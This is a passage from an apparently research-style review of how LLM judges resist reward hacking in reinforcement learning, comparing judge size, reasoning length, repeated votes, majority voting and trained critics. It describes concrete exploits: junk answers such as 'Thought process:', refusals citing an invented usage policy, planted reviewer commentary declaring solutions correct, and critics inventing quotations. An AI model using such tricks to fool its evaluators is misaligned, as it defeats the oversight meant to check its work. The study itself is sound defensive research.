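when t is below t*. Above t*, more samples never hurt. Take t = 250. A judge that is off by 9 standard deviations has t* = 246, so there is no limit on useful samples. At 10 standard deviations the best k is about 8, and at 12 it is about 3. A slightly worse judge can turn an unlimited benefit into a very small budget. The threshold depends on the temperature as well as the judge, so sample count alone doesn't measure pressure. With weak selection, a thousand samples may exert less pressure than ten with strong selection.

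Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same behaviour in language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored the answers using a simple prompt. The error was lowest at a finite k, and for fixed k it was lowest at an intermediate temperature. A more detailed judging prompt left the best k almost unchanged but lowered the best temperature, so stronger selection worked better with the better judge. When they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to check each step of a solution, as the judge, the error kept falling almost steadily as k grew. They describe these results as qualitative support and did not use the formula to predict the best k for a language model.

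The slides for the ICML talk contain a general condition that is more useful in practice. Halder and Pehlevan explain that selection helps when higher scores go with lower error. A finite best k can appear when the answers with larger errors also have the scores that vary most around the average. A developer can estimate both relationships from labelled samples of the starting policy, before any optimization. Judges with the same average accuracy could differ in the second relationship, and so withstand very different amounts of sampling.

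## Judge size and reasoning length as measures of scrutiny

A developer choosing a judge can look up its parameter count and count its reasoning tokens, which are the tokens it writes between reading an answer and scoring it. Both figures are available before training, which makes them attractive measures of scrutiny. Parameter count limits how much the judge can have learned about good answers, and it is the same for every answer the judge scores. The number of reasoning tokens varies from answer to answer, and a non-reasoning judge writes none.

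If either figure measures scrutiny, judges with more of it should withstand exploitation for longer. Liu and colleagues varied both.

### Judges trained on the same data

The judges began as Qwen3 models and learned to imitate the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which had scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters, because reasoning judges take more compute to train and run. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score (distillation), and then were trained with reinforcement learning to match the score.

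Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gold judge periodically scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Under the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum proxy reward of 9. Their gold scores rose and then fell at every judge size. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but every policy was severely exploiting its judge by the end. Liu and colleagues plot these curves but don't tabulate them, so there is no published figure for how many steps of delay each extra billion parameters adds. They also tried penalising KL divergence for the Llama policy under the 14-billion-parameter judge, but none of the four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented the exploitation.

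The direction matches the results of Gao and colleagues, whose fitted coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. Among judges trained on the same labels, size seems to affect when exploitation begins, though in this range it did not determine whether exploitation happened.

Other studies disagree about how much the size of the reward model matters. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training. Raychev and colleagues (2025), in an unaccepted submission, report that the scale of the reward model matters most. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, for image and video generation. In *RewardDance*, they trained reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters and concluded that the large ones resist exploitation. Their evidence is that rewards from the large models still varied a lot late in training, whereas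 under small ones the policy collapsed into producing uniform, high-scoring outputs. High variance shows that the policy has not collapsed in this way, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, since a judge that scored images at random would also produce varied rewards.

### Larger judges can be easier to fool

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a failed training run. The policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had 72 billion. The judge also had a reference answer, so it only had to check whether the policy's answer matched. The policy's answers nevertheless shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them contained only the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of the policy's empty answers.

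Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such strings as answers to questions from five datasets. The strings included a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of the strings answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate rose and fell as the judges got larger. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge, however, barely agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Averaged over all junk strings and datasets, the false-positive rate was 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 66.8% for the 72-billion-parameter judge. Yet the larger of these two was more accurate on VerifyBench, a benchmark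 of ordinary answers with references, scoring 94.3% against 89.1%.

Zhao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The smallest model may reject an answer just because its text differs from the reference. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters may detect a loose similarity without being able to verify it, while those of 7 and 14 billion can compare the answers properly. The largest models may solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's answer.

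If that account is right, a large judge should do better when it can't see the question. On GSM8K, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because removing the question also makes the prompt shorter and the task plainer. A judge without a reference answer, such as Wang's, also can't use this remedy.

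Training made more difference than size on this type of exploit. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 labelled answers from earlier work and 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. Its average false-positive rate on the ten strings fell from 12.6% to 0.1%, although none of those strings was in the training data. A model of the same size trained on only the 160,000 answers accepted 1.1%.

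The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liu's team trained all its judges on the same scores, so the non-reasoning judges differed mainly in size. Zhao's size comparison used off-the-shelf judges, whose behavior came from their general training, with no specific preparation for empty answers. The studies also measure different things. The rate at which judges accept ten fixed strings is a starting false-positive rate for a narrow class of exploits, and it is weak evidence of how they handle fluent wrong answers. Still, a scale based on parameter count would have rated the judge in the failed run as very safe, because it had about ten times as many parameters as the policy.

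### Reasoning judges and the late rise in gold score

When Liu and colleagues trained policies under judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring, the policies again earned almost the maximum proxy reward, but this time their gold scores kept rising too. A policy trained under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge ended with a much higher gold score than one trained under the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, so ranking these two judges by parameter count puts them in the wrong order.

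Reasoning helped the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, less than it helped the larger ones. The gold score peaked higher and then fell less with the reasoning judge than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but it still fell.

In the successful runs, gold scores climbed slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues suspected that the policies had found an effective strategy by then. They inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained under the 4-billion-parameter judge, and all of them were refusals justified by an invented usage policy, a trick that also misled the gold judge.

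The judging prompt already contained a rule to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor work, because earlier trials had produced similar behaviour. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several more times to target this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained under a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, also with misleading outputs. The policies that began as Qwen models did not reach this level. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in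 starting model.

### Two meanings of resistance

"Resistance" could mean that the judge's scores keep agreeing with the gold judge's as training proceeds. By that definition, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters did very well. Gao's team uses the peak in gold score to mark the onset of overoptimization, and with these judges the gold score did not peak within 1,200 steps.

It could also mean that bad answers keep getting low scores. By that definition the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge failed, since it gave nearly full marks to a policy that had stopped helping users. The policy was exploiting the judge by step 1,100, when Liu and colleagues took their published example, and the timing of the sudden rise suggests that the exploitation may have begun some hundreds of steps earlier. On this reading, reasoning delayed exploitation compared with the non-reasoning judges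 but then allowed a very deep form of it.

These two kinds of resistance can work against each other. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and they may have copied its blind spots too. A policy that learned to fool one of these judges would then also have learned to fool the gold judge. Liu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained under those judges earned high proxy rewards but poor gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation is essential to an effective reasoning judge, but the result is equally consistent with distillation making the judge's weaknesses match those of the gold judge. Copied weaknesses can't fully explain the policies' success, though, because they also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to teach any of the judges.

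*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Scale Labs, describes a related failure in which the standard itself is incomplete. Its judges scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. Stronger judges reduced exploitation, but when the rubric left out important ways to fail, judges using it rated the trained policy above the original model, while judges without it rated the original higher. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, a change that even a judge applying the rubric perfectly would reward.

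An experiment that ranks judges by how well they resist being fooled needs an evaluator that the policy is unlikely to fool when it fools the judge. For open-ended writing, a stronger language model from a different developer isn't enough.

### Close in agreement, far apart in training

Before using their judges for training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each agreed with the gold judge on 738 test answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All the judges that reason were trained with reinforcement learning, and those labeled "distilled" also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

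| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | High, with a late rise |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Severe exploitation |
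| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | High, with a late rise |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | More severe exploitation than medium effort |

Agreement was a poor predictor of how policy training turned out. The judge with the highest agreement had detailed rubrics written by the gold judge for each prompt, but policies still exploited it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation differed in agreement by 0.05, far too small a difference to be meaningful with 738 examples, but their policies' gold scores moved in opposite directions.

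The test answers came from a pool of existing language models, none of which had been trained against these judges. If a trick appears in one such answer in 10,000, a sample of 738 has only a 7% chance of containing it. Two judges could then agree equally well with the gold judge on the whole test, even if one would score the trick 0 and the other 9. Once training makes the trick common, this difference matters more than the judges' similarity on all other answers.

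Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when the rewards for a policy's answers have low variance, the training gradient is small, however accurate the reward model is. A judge that ranks four answers perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 therefore trains a policy less effectively than its accuracy suggests. This probably explains little of the table, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which cancels differences that are purely in scale. Under other methods, two judges with identical accuracy can exert different pressure on the same policy.

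Parameter count also leaves out what the judge has to compare the answer with. Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rank three sources of reward from most to least resistant to exploitation: verifiers for reasoning tasks, a generative judge given the true answer, and a generative judge given the best of several answers sampled from a fine-tuned model. The last two can use judges of the same size. But the 72-billion-parameter judge in Zhao's failed run had a reference answer, so having one helps only if the judge actually makes the comparison.

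### Allowed, written and useful reasoning

A judge's reasoning length can mean the number of tokens it is allowed to write, the number it actually writes, or the number it uses to check the answer. These numbers can differ greatly, and papers and system settings often give only the limit.

In policy training, Liu and colleagues allowed their judges up to 4,096 tokens per verdict. When they measured the 8-billion-parameter judge with high reasoning effort, it wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning, about a quarter of that limit. A judge may also write no reasoning at all, even with reasoning mode on. The original Qwen3-1.7B, before fine-tuning, often did this, and Liu and colleagues give this as the reason it was the only model that didn't judge better in that mode. The limit also wouldn't reflect the change if a judge's replies became shorter during training.

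The number of tokens a judge writes is a better measure of scrutiny, and Liu's team tested it. They ran the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of reasoning. The trained judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, nearly a fivefold increase at each step. Agreement with the gold judge rose by 6.1 points from low to medium and by 3.4 from medium to high.

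In training, policies reached high proxy rewards faster under the low-effort judge than under the medium-effort one and exploited it more severely. Medium effort gave stronger policies, particularly the one that started as Qwen2.5, but their gold scores were lower on average than those reached under high effort. Gold scores therefore rose with reasoning length across the three judges, but reasoning length was not the only difference between them. The low-effort judge had 125,000 training examples, against about 165,000 for the others, because Liu and colleagues kept only the gold judge's reasoning that led to the same score as high effort. And since the highest gold scores came at least partly from misleading the gold judge, the order may reflect how closely each judge copied it more than how well each detected bad answers.

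Elsewhere, more written reasoning made judges worse. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step before deciding, then took the majority of five sampled verdicts. The table compares this method with a single immediate verdict, showing how often two Qwen2.5 judges accepted the junk strings, as a percentage averaged over the ten strings. Multi-subject RLVR is a set of factual and general-knowledge questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

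| Dataset | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning and vote | 72B, immediate | 72B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0 | 34.6 | 51.4 | 5.3 |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 23.9 | 62.3 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 51.6 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| AIME | 3.9 | 4.2 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Average | 12.6 | 40.4 | 66.8 | 50.9 |

The extra reasoning and voting tripled the smaller judge's average false-positive rate, and on grade-school maths (GSM8K) the judge went from fairly safe to accepting almost anything. The larger judge improved on general questions and got worse on GSM8K. The Llama models showed a different pattern. The 8-billion-parameter version's acceptance rate for junk fell from 85.6% to 42.5% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter version's rose from 83.4% to 96.7% on GSM8K. Because the experiment added reasoning and voting together, it can't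 show which was responsible, but it does show that neither more tokens nor more verdicts reliably reduces this kind of error. A scale based on written tokens would record more scrutiny in every case, even when the judge accepted more junk.

Liu and colleagues reproduce the gold judge's reasoning about one of the misleading refusals, and it shows how a judge can waste tokens. The judge treats the policy's invented rule as real, finds that the refusal complies with it, asserts that there is no adversarial content and gives a score of 9. It addresses the right question but reaches the wrong verdict because it takes its premises from the text it is supposed to be checking. Ten times as much reasoning from the same premises would presumably lead to the same verdict.

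Reasoning that does examine the answer can vary in breadth and depth, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Beyond Length Scaling*. They built breadth examples by sampling several assessments of the same pair of answers and merging them into one that covered many criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. For depth examples, a model first solved the task itself, then used its solution to judge the answers on at most about three criteria. Neither kind has a fixed length, so a judge could spend 500 tokens on five criteria or on working through one calculation.

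Zhang and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each kind and tested how often they picked the better of two answers. After the first stage of training, the breadth version was right 69.3% of the time on questions of preference and 70.2% on questions of correctness. The depth version scored 65.9% and 72.8%. Their averages were almost the same (69.8% and 69.4%), so a single figure for judge quality would have hidden the difference.

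After further training by reinforcement learning, both versions scored 71.0% on preference. On correctness, the depth version scored 77.7% and the breadth version 71.5%, which was below the 76.4% of a version trained on ordinary unstructured reasoning. These tests used fixed pairs of answers, so they suggest where each judge would be vulnerable but don't measure resistance to a policy in training. In one problem from Wang's experiments, for example, the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. A judge that repeats the addition will find the mistake, but one that spends its tokens on clarity and completeness will find little to criticise.

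Depth's success seems to contradict Zhao's suggestion that large judges go wrong by solving the problem themselves. The difference may be that Zhang's judges use their solutions to assess the two candidate answers, whereas Zhao's team suspects that large judges compare theirs with the reference and ignore the candidate. Solving the problem is useful scrutiny only when the judge uses its solution to evaluate the policy's answer.

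A developer can test whether a judge uses its reasoning to check answers by taking answers that the judge accepts, changing one number in each so that it becomes wrong, and counting how often the verdict changes. If 200 tokens of reasoning raise that share from 40% to 80%, the judge is using at least some of the reasoning to check. If the share stays at 40%, the extra tokens haven't helped the judge catch this kind of error.

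## Repeated verdicts and critiques as measures of scrutiny

A developer who can't use a larger judge can ask the same judge for several verdicts on each answer, or have another model write a critique for the judge to read. Both are easy to count, but whether eight verdicts provide eight times the scrutiny of one depends on how often verdicts on the same answer are wrong together.

### The variance of an average

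Suppose the judge scores every answer k times and the policy receives the average as its reward. Call the difference between a vote's score and the score the answer deserves the vote's error. Let σ² be the variance of this error across answers, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same answer. The variance of the average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

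$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

More votes shrink only the second term. The table gives the share of the original variance that remains.

| Votes | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 85% | 98% |
| 8 | 30% | 56% | 74% | 96% |
| 32 | 23% | 52% | 71% | 95% |
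| No limit | 20% | 50% | 70% | 95% |

With ρ = 0.5, eight votes leave 56% of the variance, and adding more votes never reduces it below 50%. In general, k correlated votes reduce variance as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, eight votes are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes, and a million are equivalent to about 2.

Repeated verdicts from the same judge have shown high correlations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled such verdicts on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 adversarial pairs of answers. The correlation ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for judges from the developer MiniMax. Eight votes from a Qwen3 judge are therefore worth about 1.05 independent votes, and eight from a MiniMax judge about 1.4.

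### What averaging leaves in place

The formula is easier to interpret if each vote's error is split into the judge's average error on that answer, which every vote shares, and noise that differs from vote to vote. The shared part has variance ρσ² and the noise has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging more votes shrinks the noise toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer's expected reward is 0.9 whether the reward is the average of one vote, eight or a thousand. Averaging eight votes only reduces the standard deviation of the reward, from 0.30 to 0.11. Training raises the probability of answers with high expected reward, so adding votes doesn't change the policy's incentive to produce this one.

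*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic scoring, also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, among answers that are equally correct, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) splits a judge's unreliability into four layers: instability between runs, systematic biases such as preferring whichever answer comes first, sensitivity to the prompt and temperature, and disagreement between judge models. Repeating the same call addresses only the instability between runs.

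This also limits what experiments with artificial noise can show. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on coding tasks while randomly flipping unit test results, with new flips drawn each time a prompt came up again. The paper notes that these runs don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. A training recipe that copes well with such flips could still fail against a judge that makes far fewer errors but always makes them on the same kind of answer.

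Averaging repeated verdicts may speed up exploitation. Suppose a judge accepts a policy's correct answer to a problem half the time and its wrong answer to the same problem 80% of the time. With one verdict per answer, the wrong answer scores higher 40% of the time, the correct one scores higher 10% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With eight averaged verdicts per answer, the wrong answer scores higher 85% of the time and the correct one 6%. Averaging makes the reward less noisy, so it favors the judge's preferred answer more consistently. This helps training when the judge prefers the correct answer and hurts it when the judge prefers the wrong one.

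### Majority voting

Taking the majority verdict, by contrast, changes the expected reward, because it makes the judge's more likely verdict on each answer even more likely. If the judge has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of nine independent votes accepts it about 27% of the time. If the judge has a 60% chance, the majority accepts it about 73% of the time. With 25 votes, these figures become 15% and 85%.

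The votes here are independent because p, the judge's chance of accepting, is fixed for a given answer. The correlation in the previous formula appears when p varies between answers. Yang and colleagues used this idea to predict the accuracy of juries made of repeated samples from one judge. They gave each example its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. On LLMBar, the median prediction error was 0.008, compared with 0.078 when all votes were treated as independent. Larger juries made little difference. The smallest Qwen3 judge scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

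Majority voting can improve a judge's results on a labelled test while making the judge easier to exploit. Suppose 90% of the starting policy's wrong answers are of one kind and 10% are of another. With one vote, the judge accepts 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second, for an overall false-positive rate of 15%. A majority of nine votes lowers the overall rate to 7% but raises the rate for the second kind to 73%. If training teaches the policy to produce only wrong answers of the second kind, the judge will therefore accept more of them with nine votes than with one.

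Something like this may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge accepted far more junk answers to grade-school maths problems when it reasoned and voted. If reasoning raised the chance of accepting a junk answer above one half, voting would have raised it further.

A developer can check for this before training by drawing, say, 20 verdicts on each of a few hundred wrong answers. The average acceptance rate is the ordinary false-positive rate. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts more than half the time is more useful, because majority voting makes the judge accept those answers even more often.

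### Votes from different judges

Using several different models lowers the correlation between judges' errors, but less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten open-weight judges. The variance of their mean vote is then 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85 times that of ten independent judges, so the panel is equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes. The best single judge outperformed the panel because majority voting diluted that judge's verdicts with redundant votes from weaker judges.

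An average correlation may also understate the problem, because judges may agree most on the errors that matter most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language-model judges 84 cases in which a cheaper "decision model" was confidently wrong. The judges repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, when about 50% would be expected. Some of these may not be real errors, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that several people had rated. Still, a policy trained against one judge learns that judge's most reliable errors, and these figures suggest a second judge would share many of them.

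Even so, a mixed panel is the only form of voting discussed so far that can remove an error completely. If one judge always accepts a trick and four others never do, the majority rejects it. The first judge alone would accept it no matter how many times it voted.

### DeepSeek-GRM

Another way to make one model's votes less alike is to have it judge by different criteria each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge called DeepSeek-GRM that writes its own principles for the question, uses them to critique the answers, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. They trained it from Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning to give the best answer the highest score. Each sample can produce different principles, and the method adds up the scores from all samples.

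They also trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a set of principles and critiques had led to a correct judgement. It ranks the samples, and only the higher-ranked half count towards the vote. The table shows percentage accuracy at choosing the best answer on four benchmarks. PPE Preference contains human preferences, and PPE Correctness contains tasks with checkable answers. "Greedy" means that the judge always picked the most probable next token, while the other rows use random sampling.

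| Verdicts | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1, sampled | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8, best half | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32, best half | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Eight votes scored 2.7 points higher than one sampled verdict, and 32 votes scored another 0.4 points higher. Part of the first gain only offsets the noise from random sampling, since 32 votes scored just 1.1 points higher than a single greedy verdict.

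Filtering eight samples with the meta reward model gave better results than taking 32 unfiltered ones. This makes sense because the filter learned from labelled examples which critiques are unreliable, so it can reduce the error that the votes share. The filter is also another fixed model that a policy could exploit. A policy that learned to elicit critiques the filter rates highly would get past both the judge and the filter.

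Voting helped least on PPE Correctness, where 32 votes raised accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave the judge a reference answer, one greedy verdict scored 91.6%. The content of each verdict also mattered more than the number of verdicts in another comparison, where eight votes without the principle-writing step averaged 68.0%, less than a single greedy verdict with it.

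Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare votes with parameters. On Reward Bench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, and one greedy verdict from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. For lack of resources, they gave the larger version much less training as a judge (only 50,000 examples and no reinforcement learning), so the two scores don't establish an exchange rate between votes and size.

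These gains are mainly on benchmarks. The answers being compared were fixed in advance, and none came from a policy optimized against DeepSeek-GRM. Liu, Wang and colleagues leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work and name its slowness as an obstacle, although the votes can run in parallel.

### Eight votes, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics problems like those in AIME. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. They sampled the judge eight times for each solution and used the share of votes in favour as the reward. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it attempted them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

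In the baseline, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the debate version, a critic first wrote an argument against the solution, and the judge read both. The same policy model wrote the solutions and the critiques under different prompts, and trained on both at once. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a policy with the answer key as the reward.

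| Reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent. The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and only one run used the answer key.

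The larger difference came after the peak. Under the judge alone, accuracy fell while reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which can be written as

$$\text{MCC}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{w(1-w)}}$$

where TPR is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, a is the policy's accuracy and w is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.71. If the judge comes to accept 24 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.35. If instead it still accepts 8 wrong ones but a persuasive critic gets it to reject 24 of the correct ones, the MCC falls to 0.39. The false-positive rate would miss that second failure, which is why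 MCC suits an experiment with a critic.

The MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate. Averaging eight votes therefore did not prevent exploitation in the baseline. The main experiment doesn't show how much the averaging helped or hurt, because Kenton and colleagues did not vary the number of votes in it.

The votes failed together because the judge read the same planted commentary each time it voted on a solution. The policy had learned to write this commentary in the voice of the judge or of a critic, declaring the solution sound. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch, given that letter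 8 has already been typed. The policy assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, and gets 128. It then adds remarks from an imaginary "Bob" and "Judge" who find no errors. The real judge repeats the policy's assumption and accepts the solution. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

The judge's visible replies also shrank during the baseline run, from about 3,000 words to 500, and its evaluations became more superficial. Across the eight votes on each solution, visible checking fell from about 24,000 words to 4,000, but a scale that counts votes would have shown constant scrutiny.

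A side experiment changed the type of judgement while keeping the number of judgements roughly equal. The judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, with seven votes per solution. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that assessed solutions individually about as many times. The run was preliminary, but it is direct evidence that judges giving similar numbers of verdicts can differ in how well they protect against exploitation.

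The critic's effect is hard to estimate because the main runs also differed in how they trained the policy. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate policy may therefore have moved less far from its starting point. Their metrics don't include KL divergence, which would have helped to separate lower optimization pressure from higher scrutiny. Comparisons between different critic set-ups avoid most of this problem.

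### Trading judge strength for critique turns

Kenton and colleagues made one such comparison with a weakened judge. They switched off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. They trained policies under this judge with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the policy.

The weakened judge was most stable with the rebuttal, less stable with only the critic, and least stable alone. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the policy nearly matched the accuracy reached under the standard judge with a critic. The rebuttal, one extra turn of at most 150 words, therefore made up for most of what the judge lost when it stopped reasoning at length.

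This is the closest these experiments come to a measured exchange rate between judge strength and critique. It is only partial, because the rebuttal restored accuracy but not the judge's agreement with the answer key. That agreement started lower than under the standard judge, then declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the level of agreement. The exchange rate also isn't constant, since a rebuttal brought no benefit under the standard judge in preliminary runs. It comes from a single pair of judge settings, which isn't enough to estimate how much a second rebuttal would help or how the rate would change for a judge of another size.

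Scrutiny through the rebuttal also takes compute. The policy is a stronger model than the judge and can reason privately at any length before it writes its 150 words. Some of the work of checking has moved from the judge to the policy, and a count of the judge's tokens would miss it.

### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic is also an optimizer, with the judge's verdict as its reward. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. They had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalize longer ones, and they expect that without such restrictions, the critic will by default learn to exploit the judge during debate training. The limits also prevent the critic from explaining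 a subtle error at length.

Even with limits, the critiques mixed real checking with bluster. Some pointed out steps that the solution had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem or insisted in capital letters on a catastrophic flaw. Under the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it was rewarded only for rejections. More critique turns can thus add misleading text for the judge to sort out.

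Training the critic matters, as does the number of turns. In preliminary runs, adding a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than using the judge alone. A critic trained alongside the policy can respond to new tricks as they appear, which a frozen judge cannot do, however many votes are taken. The post also hypothesizes that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process counters it. The experiments fit that hypothesis but cover only one family of models and one kind of task.

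This protection takes more compute. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, and every solution needed a critique before the judge could score it. The two roles may interfere with each other if they share weights, but separate weights would double the memory required.

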